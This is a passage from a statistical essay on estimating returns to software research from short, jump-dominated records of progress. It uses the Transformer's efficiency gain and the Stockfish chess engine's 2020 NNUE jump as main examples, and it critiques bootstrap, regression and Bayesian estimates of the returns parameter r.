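Variants of the bootstrap have similar problems. The wild bootstrap keeps every observation but randomly flips the sign of its deviation from the average. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) notes that the limiting distribution of this method is also random when the variance is infinite. Subsampling, which uses samples smaller than the original, gives correct results in large samples. But *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor, 2013) reports that its confidence sets are much wider than those of the ordinary bootstrap. Subsampling also doesn't help when the data cover a decade without jumps.

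### Medians and trimmed averages

The median increment is much more stable than the average. In the ten-year example, the true median is 0.31, and most ten-year records give an estimate close to that. Dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging has a similar effect if the record contains at most one jump.

These methods are stable because they estimate a different quantity. The median describes a typical year, while total progress depends on the mean. Ten years at 0.3 log units a year would multiply efficiency by 20, and ten years at 0.7 by about 1,100.

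The median increment is a sensible forecast for next year, which has a 90 per cent chance of passing without a jump, but it fails over longer periods. The most likely number of jumps in a decade is one, so ten times the median increment is too low even as a forecast of a typical decade.

Analysts sometimes "winsorise" data, replacing extreme values with less extreme ones. Müller notes that the estimate then refers to a population altered in the same way. This makes sense if the extreme values are recording errors. But the Transformer was a real improvement, so a forecaster who replaces its value with a smaller one assumes that no improvement as large will happen again.

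### Modelling the jumps that are missing

Another approach is to estimate the tail of the distribution and use it to calculate how much unseen jumps add to the mean. This needs several observations from the tail, but Müller warns that even samples of 50 or 100 contain only a few, so methods that assume an accurate estimate of the tail become misleading.

His own test is meant to allow for this uncertainty by modelling the eight largest and eight smallest values separately and treating the average of the rest as approximately normal. In the simulation with 50 observations, it reduced the error rate from 18.8 to 12.2 per cent. He recommends at least 50 independent observations, or 25 for a version that uses four values at each end, and eleven years of annual data provide far fewer than either.

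Every method must assume something about the tail, because a jump too rare to appear in the record can still change the mean. Müller cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which shows that without such an assumption, no sample, however large, gives useful information about a mean.

Auditors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Most entries in a company's accounts are correct, so most of the errors recorded in a sample are zero. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes 55 accounts-receivable populations with a median error rate of 2.4 per cent. At that rate, a sample of 100 entries contains about two errors. If a sample contains none, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the usual confidence interval has no width. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells helped to develop a method that still gives an upper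 limit in this case. It assumes that no entry is overstated by more than its recorded value.

An analyst can likewise assume a maximum size for jumps. If jumps had a 26 per cent chance of occurring each year, only 5 per cent of decades would contain none, so 26 per cent is a reasonable upper limit on their annual probability after a decade without jumps. If no jump exceeds 4 log units, the upper limit on mean growth is about 0.3 + 0.26 × 4, or 1.3 log units a year. The t-interval for the same decade ends at 0.37. But the new limit depends on the assumed maximum, and raising that maximum to 6 log units raises the limit to 1.9.

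### How much data fat tails require

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure, κ (kappa), of how slowly averaging reduces error. Let M(n) be the average absolute error in the sum of n independent observations. He defines κ by:

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ))

For normal data, κ is 0 and the error of the sum grows as √n. If κ is 1, the error grows as fast as the sum, so averaging more data doesn't reduce it. Taleb considers the normal approximation highly unreliable when κ is above 0.15. Unlike the tail index, κ applies to a particular sample size, so it can be used to compare distributions with finite and infinite variance.

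The ten-year example has a κ of 0.34. Pareto data with a tail index of 3 have finite variance, but their κ over 30 observations is almost the same, at 0.32. Finite variance therefore does not guarantee that ordinary methods work in samples of this size.

Taleb also uses κ to calculate that 543 observations from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 are needed to match the precision of 30 normal ones. This figure appears far too high. It comes from an approximate formula based on sums of only two observations, whereas applying his definition to his values of κ for longer sums gives a little over 60. Needing twice as much data is still a substantial increase, but much smaller than needing 18 times as much.

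By the same definition, ten years of data in the example reduce error as much as about six years of normal data would. This loss of precision is moderate. The larger problem is that the t-interval does not reflect it in the third of decades that have no jump.

### Technologies with nearly normal increments

Ordinary statistical methods can work well on short records of technological progress. For *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected annual costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus normally distributed noise.

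They tested the model by pretending to be at past dates. Each forecast used only the five most recent annual changes, and they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The model predicts that squared errors should grow in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated growth rate. With m = 5, the second term is larger for forecasts more than five years ahead.

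The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicted. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. The errors then closely followed the predicted distribution, and the researchers found "little evidence for heavy tails".

Their test could have missed moderately heavy tails, because estimating volatility from only five changes produces some extreme standardised errors even if the noise is normal. But the test would have revealed jumps like those in the ten-year example. A jump after five ordinary years would produce an error about 40 times the estimated annual standard deviation, and even a few errors that large would stand out.

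The rule for choosing the 53 technologies could favour smooth progress, but it probably made little difference in practice. It excluded any series whose average improvement failed a one-sided t-test at the 10 per cent level, which requires a t-statistic of at least 1.28. A series with one jump and no other progress has a t-statistic of 1, so it would always fail. However, none of the 13 excluded series, which include crude oil, sugar and corn, varied enough from year to year to contain a jump of 4 log units.

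A more important limitation is that most technologies in the sample are chemicals whose costs fell by about 10 per cent a year or less. Faster-improving technologies were more volatile. The cost of DNA sequencing, for example, fell by 0.84 log units a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Unit costs and prices are also averages over many products and producers, so a breakthrough may affect them only gradually.

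Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to this relationship. For language models, which Gundlach and colleagues found improved by 0.74 log units a year, the line predicts an annual standard deviation of about 0.58. Eleven years of data would then give a relative standard error of 24 per cent, or 33 per cent if shocks carry over as strongly as they did in the cost data. The jump-based calculation for language models gives 75 per cent. Using the smaller error is justified only if AI software progresses in the same way as the other technologies, but none of the 53 cost series varied enough to contain a single-year change as large as the Transformer's log gain of 5.9.

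## How one jump can decide a fitted elasticity

A jump adds the same amount to ten years of progress whether it comes in the second year or the ninth, so its date does not change the average growth rate. The date does matter when fitting the whole Jones law. The law's exponents β and λ are elasticities, which give the percentage change in the growth rate when efficiency or research input changes by one per cent. To estimate β, an analyst has to judge whether progress became harder as efficiency rose, which depends on when the progress happened.

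### The date of the jump

Suppose efficiency rises by 8 log units in ten years, 4 of them in a single jump and the other 4 steadily, at 0.4 a year. Research input grows by 0.3 log units a year. An analyst measures efficiency at the start, after five years and after ten, and assumes λ = 1, meaning that doubling research input doubles the growth rate.

Erdil and colleagues derive an exact relation for three such measurements. With λ = 1, the Jones law implies that A^β rises in proportion to the research done. Comparing the rise over ten years with the rise over the first five removes the unknown constant θ:

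((A₁₀/A₀)^β − 1) / ((A₅/A₀)^β − 1) = R₁₀/R₅

Here R₅ and R₁₀ are the total research done in the first five years and in all ten. At a growth rate of 0.3, their ratio is (e^3 − 1)/(e^1.5 − 1), or 5.48. If a is the log gain in the first five years, the relation becomes:

(e^(8β) − 1) / (e^(aβ) − 1) = 5.48

Only β is unknown, and r is 1/β:

| Timing of progress | Gain in years 1–5 | Gain in years 6–10 | β | r | Simple ratio g_A/g_I |
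|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the first half | 6 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| All 8 units spread evenly | 4 | 4 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Jump in the second half | 2 | 6 | 0.097 | 10 | 2.7 |

A jump one month before the midpoint gives an r of 1.2, and the same jump two months later gives 10.

The timing of the jump matters because it changes how much progress each unit of research appears to produce. Research input keeps growing, so the second half of the series contains 4.5 times as much research as the first. If progress is even, both halves show the same gain, so the gain per unit of research falls by a factor of 4.5. If the jump comes early, the second half shows only a third of the first half's gain, and the gain per unit falls by a factor of 13. If the jump comes late, the second half shows three times the first half's gain, and the gain per unit falls by a factor of only 1.5.

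In the Jones law, the gain per unit of research is proportional to A^(−β), so it can fall only if efficiency, A, rises. The midpoint of the efficiency range is 4 log units higher in the second half than in the first, whenever the jump occurs, so β is roughly the logarithm of the fall divided by 4. This gives 0.65 for the early jump, 0.375 for even progress and 0.10 for the late jump, fairly close to the exact values. A late jump therefore looks like weak diminishing returns, because efficiency rose enormously yet new gains seem hardly more difficult to find. Dividing 1 by such a small β gives a very large r.

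A larger jump can make the calculation fail. If a late jump exceeds about 5.1 of the 8 units, β is negative, which would mean that ideas become easier to find as efficiency rises, and r no longer has a useful meaning. An early jump of that size gives an r of about 0.86. The Transformer accounts for 5.9 of the 8.1 log units that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to 2012 to 2023, and it appeared in 2017, close to the middle of the period. It could count as early or late, depending on the dates an analyst chose and how much of its gain had arrived by the midpoint.

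The choice of λ matters too:

| Assumed λ | r with an early jump | r with even progress | r with a late jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | none (β is negative) |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Extremely large | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 |

The last row follows from a limit that Erdil and colleagues use to defend the simple ratio. If λ is very large, almost all effective research happens at the end of each period, and r approaches the simple ratio for the second half alone, which is efficiency growth between the last two measurements divided by the growth of research input. The estimate therefore still depends on which half contains the jump.

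The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a shortcut that gives a narrower range. They divided the logarithm of the fall in research productivity by the rise in efficiency between the starts of the two periods. In the example, this gives an r of 2.3 for the early jump and 5.0 for the late one. The range is narrower because of an error in the approximation, and that error is small only when the two periods are short and far apart. Erdil and colleagues advise against ever using the method, since anyone with the data for it can solve the exact relation instead.

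### Leaving out the Transformer

The simple ratio g_A/g_I depends on the size of a jump but not on its date. It is proportional to the total log gain, so an innovation that accounts for half of that gain also accounts for half of r.

The Transformer's estimated gain of 352-fold has a natural logarithm of 5.86, or 59 per cent of the 10.0 log units in the 2024 regression's 22,000-fold total. Removing the Transformer leaves 41 per cent of that total, so r would also fall to 41 per cent of its original value. Any estimate of r between 1 and 2.4 would then fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate would fall from 1 to 0.41, and the estimate implied by tenfold annual progress would fall from 2.1 to 0.87.

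*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If one innovation were equally dominant in each subfield, leaving it out would reduce these estimates to between 0.5 and 0.8. The 90 per cent intervals already reach below 1 in two of the three subfields.

The figure of 59 per cent combines a gain from one study with a total from another. Other combinations give quite different results:

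| Transformer's gain | Total gain | Transformer's share | Highest r that would fall to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (Ho and colleagues, first version) | 22,000 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 9.6 (Ho and colleagues, published version) | 22,000 | 23% | 1.3 |
| 352 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 22,000 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 352 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3,360 | 72% | 3.6 |

In the published version of the regression study, the gain of 9.6 has a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Ho and colleagues add that the estimate may be too low if the Transformer also gave developers a productive way to use more compute.

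One argument for dropping the Transformer is that a forecaster may want to know what research will achieve over the next few years if nothing comparable turns up. Another is that a general claim about the returns to research should not depend on a single discovery, and readers should be told if it does.

The argument against removing the Transformer is stronger if the aim is to estimate average returns. Much of the research in the denominator was a search for discoveries of this kind, and it produced the Transformer. Removing the greatest success while still counting all the failed research biases r downwards. The calculation also assumes that nothing would have replaced the Transformer, and it leaves out the possibility of better luck. A second discovery of the same size would have raised every estimate by 59 per cent and lifted any r above 0.63 over the threshold.

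The reduced figure therefore measures how much the estimate of r depends on one event, though it is a poor estimate of r itself. By that measure, most published estimates for AI software depend too heavily on one event to show whether the true value is above or below 1, unless the Transformer's gain was as small as the regression suggests.

As a more direct check, Ho and colleagues refitted their equation to the 127 models in their data that were not Transformers. The compute needed for a given performance then halved every 8.8 months, almost the same as the 8.4 months for the full data. This estimate is too uncertain to show that progress was just as fast without the Transformer, because its 95 per cent interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time means that the compute needed was rising. Excluding Transformers also excluded every later improvement to them, so the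 check did not isolate the effect of the original invention.

### The log-linear regression

With many dated measurements, an analyst can estimate the whole law by linear regression. Taking logarithms turns the Jones law into a sum:

ln g = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I + error

The analyst divides the record into periods short enough to treat research input as roughly constant within each. For each period, g is the growth rate of efficiency, A is the efficiency at the start and I is the average research input. Ordinary least squares then gives the values of β and λ that minimise the squared errors. Erdil and colleagues consider this method a useful first pass and a benchmark for more complicated ones.

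Taking logarithms reduces the influence of a jump. In the ten-year example, the year of the jump brings 11 times as much progress as an ordinary year, but the logarithm of its growth rate is only 2.4 higher. With annual data and λ fixed at 1, the regression gives an r between 1.5 and 3.4, depending on the year of the jump. This range is much narrower than 1.2 to 10, but it depends on steady progress in all the other years.

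#### Periods without progress

The logarithm of efficiency's growth rate is undefined for any period in which efficiency stays flat or falls. Erdil and colleagues did not use the regression for US productivity because productivity fell between 1976 and 1983. In a record of state-of-the-art software, efficiency never falls, but it stays flat between record-holders.

Dropping the flat periods would remove the evidence that research often produces nothing. Replacing zero with a small number keeps them, but the fitted r then depends on the number chosen. If all 8 log units arrive in the first of ten years and λ = 1, replacing each zero with 0.1 gives an r of 1.4, replacing it with 0.001 gives 0.8, and nothing in the data favours either number.

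Using longer periods would leave fewer zeros in the series. But research input changes more during a long period, which makes the approximation less accurate, and there are fewer periods to fit. Erdil and colleagues know of no principled way to repair the method for flat series.

#### Points of high leverage

An observation has high leverage if its explanatory variables are so unusual that the fitted equation has to pass close to it. A jump creates such observations because ln A is an explanatory variable. The jump raises the growth rate in one period, but it also raises the starting efficiency in every later period.

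The correlation between efficiency and research input makes β and λ hard to separate. A jump weakens that correlation, but the analyst then learns about β entirely by comparing the periods before the jump with those after it.

If the jump in the ten-year example comes in the ninth year, the tenth is the only year that starts at the higher efficiency. The regression has a free parameter for the difference between that year and the rest, so it fits that year's growth exactly, and an ordinary fluctuation in that growth can more than double the estimate of r. With λ now estimated from the data, r is 3.3 if growth in the tenth year is the usual 0.4 log units, 2.5 if it is 0.2, and 7.1 if it is 0.8.

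### Crediting researchers with the effect of compute

In the examples so far, research caused all the progress in the series. That assumption fails for scale-dependent innovations, because part of their measured gain comes from larger training runs.

The resulting error is easy to calculate for steady growth. Let S be the part of efficiency that research improves, and let the rest grow as a power γ of training compute C:

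A = S × C^γ

The growth rates then add up to g_A = g_S + γ g_C. Dividing by the growth of research input gives the simple estimate of r:

g_A/g_I = g_S/g_I + γ g_C/g_I

The last term is the error. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give a γ of about 0.39 for Transformers compared with LSTMs. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and research input triples, the error is 0.39 × 1.41/1.10, or 0.5. An analyst who estimated r at 1 would have credited researchers with twice what they contributed.

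This correction is an upper-end case, because it applies to progress measured against LSTMs, and the published regressions also compare Transformers with one another.

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that models of self-improving AI attribute software progress to research effort alone, or to research effort and experiment compute. To his knowledge, none explicitly includes growth in training compute as a source of measured software progress, so existing estimates of r may be far too high. Counting experiment compute as a research input does not solve this problem, because a larger final training run raises the measured gain even if the earlier experiments stay the same.

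Chan and colleagues make the same point about more recent estimates. Compute grew rapidly over the period these estimates cover, so gains that depended on more compute may look like returns to research. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than the historical data suggest if compute is fixed or grows slowly.

Ho also gives a reason to think that the estimates are too low. Many of them assume that efficiency triples each year, but his own best guess of a tenfold rise would raise the simple ratio from 1 to 2.1. Subtracting the error of 0.5 from both figures gives:

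| Annual efficiency progress | r before correction | r after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 |

If both figures are right, the faster rate more than offsets the correction. But Ho is unsure how fast software improved before the later stages of training became important. If progress accelerated only recently, efficiency was not growing at a steady exponential rate, and dividing the latest growth rate by research growth would not give r.

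Ho suspects that better data caused most of the progress, in which case growth in training compute may explain less of it. A count of researchers also omits what developers spend on data, so research input could have grown faster or slower than the count suggests, which could bias r in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out progress in later training and in tools for using models, so the true r could be higher.

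Research and compute have grown together, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate their contributions. Erdil and colleagues therefore suggest, as a minimum test for any measure of research input, that a law including it should fit significantly better than one in which research has no effect (λ = 0). Their US productivity data fail this test (p = 0.13) even though the fitted law gives a plausible r, so a precise ratio of exponents is not evidence that research caused the progress.

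### When developers choose how much compute to use

Ho and colleagues' regression has a related problem. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that developers usually know from smaller experiments how good their algorithms are, and choose the size of a training run accordingly rather than at random.

To show what this does, he simplifies the regression to a single input, the amount of training data D. The loss L then follows:

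ln L = constant − b ln D − c × year − b ε

The exponent b measures how much adding data helps, and c measures how fast the loss falls over time at a fixed D. The rate of software progress is c/b. The last term, ε, is how much better or worse a developer's software is than the trend for its year. The regression omits it because nobody observes it directly.

If developers with better software also use more data, ε and D are positively correlated. The regression then attributes part of the benefit of better software to the extra data, so it overestimates b and underestimates the rate of progress. The correlation could also be negative. A developer with superior algorithms might be able to release the leading model with a modest amount of data and see no reason to buy more. The regression would then underestimate b and overestimate progress. Whitfill proves that the bias in the estimated rate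 of progress has the opposite sign to the correlation, provided the correlation is not too strongly negative.

To gauge the size of the bias, he compares the regression's exponent, about 0.04, with the one from controlled experiments, about 0.37. If selection caused the whole difference, the regression would overstate progress about ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce an estimated tripling each year to annual growth of about 13 per cent, and an r of 1 to 0.11.

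Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Gundlach and colleagues' direct comparisons also count against such a large correction, because they imply progress of 0.74 log units a year, two thirds of the regression's rate. They are only partial evidence against it, because their rate is measured against LSTMs and includes the effect of growing compute.

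Whitfill also simulated the bias using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the regression. He set true progress at 45 per cent a year and ran 1,000 simulations for each strength of correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate was 16.5 per cent a year, and with −0.5 it was 93 per cent. If the true r were 1, the simple ratio would be about 0.4 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed software quality varies between developers.

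A large scale-dependent innovation could create this correlation. Developers who adopted the Transformer early had both better software and more reason to train large models. This would make the correlation positive and the estimated rate of progress too low. Whitfill's comparison of exponents suggests the opposite, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

Research input can respond to success in the same way. Erdil and colleagues warn that people may put more effort into a field because it looks promising, which would distort estimates of the effort's effect. In the ten-year example with an early jump, suppose the discovery attracts money and research input grows by 0.5 log units a year in the second half instead of 0.3. The fitted r falls from 1.2 to 0.9 because the extra research input appears to add no progress.

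Economists usually deal with such problems by finding an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the input. A sudden chip shortage might serve as an instrument for compute if it hit some developers harder than others for reasons unrelated to their algorithms. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for research input in their own data and found none they trusted. Whitfill also recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves. These experiments would remove the selection bias from estimates of software progress, but they would not show how many large discoveries to expect from a given amount of research.

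## Fitting a law of progress that allows jumps: the Stockfish chess engine

An analyst who fits the plain Jones law has to attribute every change in the growth rate to research input or rising difficulty, even if a lucky discovery caused it. Erdil and colleagues account for luck by turning the law into a random process. They used data from Stockfish, a free chess engine, to fit a version that allows jumps. Stockfish had the best data of any software they studied.

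### Research as a clock

Let R be the running total of I^λ, the effective amount of research done so far. Between two dates, the Jones law then gives:

A₂^β − A₁^β = βθ(R₂ − R₁)

R acts as a clock that runs faster when more research takes place. Each tick adds the same amount to A^β. To add luck, Erdil and colleagues replace the constant amount per tick with a random process X that runs on this clock:

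A₂^β − A₁^β = β[X(R₂) − X(R₁)]

The simplest choice for X is a drift-diffusion process, which changes over a short stretch of research dR by:

dX = μ dR + σ dW

The first term is steady drift, and the second is normally distributed noise with variance σ² dR. The total drift grows in proportion to the amount of research done, while the typical size of the accumulated noise grows with the square root of that amount. The model's path is continuous, so it has no jumps.

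A Lévy process can combine drift and normally distributed noise with sudden jumps. Its changes over separate intervals are independent, and those over intervals of equal length have the same distribution. The random arrivals used above to calculate the effective sample size are a special case with only jumps.

For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues chose a narrower family, the stable processes. If you add independent draws from a stable distribution, the sum has the same shape as each draw, apart from its location and scale. The distribution has four parameters:

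- Stability, α, is at most 2. At 2 the distribution is normal, and below 2 it is also the tail index.
- Skewness determines how the heavy tail is divided between rises and falls. The Stockfish model uses the maximum value, which makes every jump a rise.
- Location, μ, shifts the whole distribution. If α is above 1, it sets the average pace of progress.
- Scale, c, sets the size of ordinary fluctuations.

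Drift-diffusion is the case α = 2, so the fit could have rejected jumps if the data had not called for them.

An analyst also has to decide how luck depends on the amount of research. If λ = 1 and the number of experiments doubles for a month, expected progress doubles. If each experiment has its own luck, the noise rises by a factor of 2^(1/α), or 1.41 for normal noise. If all experiments in the same week share their luck, the noise doubles too. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially affects the estimates of λ, β and r, and that there is little theoretical basis for making it. For Stockfish they used a third version, in which X drives proportional changes in A^β and the clock slows as efficiency rises.

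### Why a model without jumps can bias the exponents

Erdil and colleagues warn that a drift-diffusion model can give biased coefficients if the series contains discontinuities. The model also requires the noise to have the same mean and median, although a few large gains raise the mean well above the median.

The bias comes from how the fit handles unexpected changes. Maximum likelihood selects the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Under normal noise, a change z standard deviations from its expected value lowers the log-likelihood by z²/2, so a jump of 20 standard deviations lowers it by 200. The fit can reduce this penalty by increasing σ, or by adjusting β and λ until the model predicts fast growth around that date. As in the ten-year example, the direction of the error depends on whether the jump came early or late.

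With a tail index of 1.5, the probability density falls roughly as z^(−2.5), so a change of 20 times the typical size lowers the log-likelihood by only about 2.5 × ln 20, or 7.5 units. The fit can therefore treat such a jump as chance, so that β and λ depend mainly on the ordinary steps.

### Data and results

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a distributed system that plays large numbers of games between versions of the engine. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. They measured efficiency by playing strength, using 255 measurements from the project's regression tests. The Chessprogramming wiki describes the tests of August 2020 as matches of 40,000 games at long time controls.

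These tests measure strength in Elo, the standard rating scale in chess. Erdil and colleagues treated a gain of ΔE Elo points as multiplying efficiency by exp(ΔE/143), so a gain of 100 points counts as a doubling.

The jump came on 6 August 2020, when the developers added NNUE, a neural network designed so that only parts of it need updating after a typical move. Until then, Stockfish had evaluated positions with formulas that experts wrote by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports gains of 93 and 89 points in two large tests. By the conversion rule, gains of this size equal a factor of about 1.9, or a log gain of about 0.64. The average step between measurements was only about 3 points, or 0.02 log units.

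The fitted values were:

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these exponents, doubling the number of tests raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, and doubling efficiency lowers it by 28 per cent. The estimate of r is below the threshold of 1, but not significantly, because a normal approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.53 to 1.12.

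Research input and efficiency were much less closely correlated than in the US productivity data, so the fit could estimate both exponents. A likelihood ratio test rejected the hypothesis that the number of tests had no effect (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues still call the evidence weaker than they would like, since a different specification or additional control variables could overturn the result.

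The simple ratio of 2.4 is efficiency growth of 55 per cent a year divided by growth in tests of 23 per cent a year. It is much higher than the fitted r of 0.825 because, according to the fitted law, Stockfish began far below its long-run path and was catching up. With the fitted r, tests growing at 23 per cent a year would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only 19 per cent.

We can estimate the size of this effect by ignoring the noise and assuming that tests grow steadily. The fitted exponents and a total gain of 5.5 log units over ten years imply that growth slowed from about 1.6 log units a year to 0.3. Using the simple ratio means counting the fast early growth as evidence of high returns.

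Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives Stockfish more weight than the other fields it studies because the Stockfish data are better. The paper treats Stockfish as weak evidence against a software-driven acceleration, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

### How much depends on the 2020 jump

The initial jump from NNUE supplied only about 12 per cent of Stockfish's total progress of 5.5 log units. It was worth a little more than a year of normal progress, since Stockfish had gained an average of about 80 points a year over the previous five years, according to the release notes for version 14. Leaving out the jump would lower the simple ratio from 2.4 to 2.1, a much smaller effect than leaving out the Transformer has on estimates for language models.

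The jump makes up a larger share of progress in a comparison of whole releases. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, includes a tournament among versions 7 to 15, run with three sets of opening positions. The step from version 11 to version 12, the first release with NNUE, accounts for 28 to 33 per cent of the total gain, though that step also includes other tuning. Even with this jump, the eight steps have an effective sample size of 5.6 to 6.3, so Stockfish's progress was far less concentrated in a few steps than that of language models.

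The estimate of the tail depends on the jump much more than the total does. To check the model, Erdil and colleagues fitted it to the first 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero. The free version assigned the later data a likelihood about 16 times higher (2.79 natural-log units), a slight advantage.

They chose the 80 per cent split so that the earlier data would include the arrival of NNUE. When the earlier data did not include it, both versions estimated an α close to 2, which means nearly normal noise. The comparison then depended on which version happened to have the smaller α and so gave the jump a higher probability. The split is sensible for testing the effect of research input, but it means the model never had to predict a large jump from data without one. An analyst who fitted the model just before August 2020 would have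 seen almost no reason to allow for jumps.

Measurement error probably also makes the small steps look more normally distributed. Both NNUE tests had 95 per cent margins of about 2 points. If the regression tests were similarly precise, the error in each was nearly as large as an average step of 3 points. The model has no separate term for this error.

The paper's simulated series also show how poorly one distribution fits both small and large changes. Erdil and colleagues note that discontinuities like the one in 2020 are rather uncommon in these series, even though the model allows jumps. A stable process uses the same α for changes of every size. Hundreds of small steps move the estimate of α towards 2, while only one observation, the 2020 jump, lowers it. The results table omits the fitted α, so readers can't calculate how often such a jump should occur under the model.

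#### What the standard error includes

Erdil and colleagues calculated the standard errors from 100 bootstrap fits but do not specify how they generated the samples. If they resampled individual observations, about 37 per cent of the samples would have omitted the jump, because (254/255)^255 is 0.37. Fits to those samples would probably have had an α close to 2.

In that case, the standard error of 0.15 means that the average r in samples with the jump could differ from the average in samples without it by at most 0.31. A larger difference would by itself produce a standard error above 0.15. A difference of 0.31 would still be enough to put one group's average at about 1.

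If Erdil and colleagues instead simulated new series from the fitted model, most samples would also have lacked a comparable jump. Either way, the bootstrap takes the model as given, so the standard error does not reflect that they chose the stable family after seeing that the series was skewed and discontinuous.

#### What happened after the jump

A Lévy process has independent increments, so a jump in X cannot change the probability of later jumps. Under the Jones law, progress also slows as efficiency rises, but Stockfish improved faster after NNUE than before.

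Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list, gives the date and rating of each release. At long time controls, Stockfish gained 48 points a year between versions 9 and 11 and 72 points a year between versions 12 and 15. In one set of tournament results from *Useful data*, the rate rose from 45 to 137 points a year over the same periods.

More testing could explain part of this. With λ = 0.39, growth 1.5 times as fast would take nearly three times as many tests, and growth three times as fast would take about 16 times as many, even before accounting for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A more natural explanation is that the neural network made new improvements possible, such as better training data and network designs.

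The number of tests also leaves out the research that led to the jump. Programmers first developed NNUE for shogi, a Japanese board game related to chess, and others later adapted it for Stockfish. Fishtest recorded the testing in chess but not the earlier work in shogi, so an estimate that attributes the gain to Fishtest activity wrongly includes the results of shogi research.

### Converting Elo into efficiency

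The estimate of r is proportional to the log gain assigned to each Elo point. If an analyst multiplies every log gain by k, the model fits equally well with β divided by k, so the estimate of r is also multiplied by k.

Erdil and colleagues cite the Stockfish project's measurements for their conversion. Their constant of 143 matches a rule on the project's *Useful data* page that a 1 per cent speedup adds 1.43 Elo points at long time controls. The page recommends this rule only for speedups below about 5 per cent.

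Larger speedups gain fewer points than the rule predicts. In an older test on the same page, an eightfold increase in thinking time raised Stockfish's strength by 218 points. Under the conversion rule, 218 points correspond to only a 4.6-fold increase. If the ratio from this test applied to the whole series, r would be about 1.13 instead of 0.825, which would put it above the threshold rather than below it.

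The gain also depends on the length of the games. According to *Useful data*, version 14 needs about 6 times as much thinking time to match version 17 in short games, but about 16 times as much in longer ones. Stockfish's improvements are therefore scale-dependent, like the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. An efficiency series based on one time control measures only part of this progress. The standard error of 0.15 also does not include the uncertainty in the conversion.

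### Four fields with one observation each

For computer vision, reinforcement learning, satisfiability (SAT) solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate per field. They measured research input by counting the authors of relevant papers. They chose a drift-diffusion model, partly because a known formula gives its exact probabilities even when observations are years apart. They also considered its noise the most realistic for the case in which research has no effect (λ = 0). The model has no jumps:

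dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. Their priors for β and λ were half-Cauchy distributions, which allow any positive value and have very heavy tails. Before the data, the 90 per cent interval for r ran from 0.027 to 37.5. One observation per field narrowed it considerably:

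| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Much of the narrowing comes from the prior. Erdil and colleagues set its time scale so that efficiency and research would both typically grow exponentially. When they do, r equals the simple ratio, which helps explain why the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are so close to that ratio. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of time scale has a significant effect.

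A field can be far from that steady path. For Stockfish, the simple ratio was 2.9 times the fitted r. If computer vision had the same discrepancy, its r would be 0.5, well below the lower end of its 90 per cent interval. The other three fields' values would still fall within their intervals.

The intervals may also be too narrow because the model excludes jumps. The prior allows large normal noise, so the intervals account for some luck, but we can't tell from one average rate whether progress came in many small steps or a few large ones. For the image-recognition networks that followed AlexNet, the five record-breaking gains implied a relative standard error of 51 per cent. An error of that size in the simple ratio for computer vision would give a 90 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 2.7. This is wider than the published interval, even though it assumes no uncertainty about the exponents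 or the research input.

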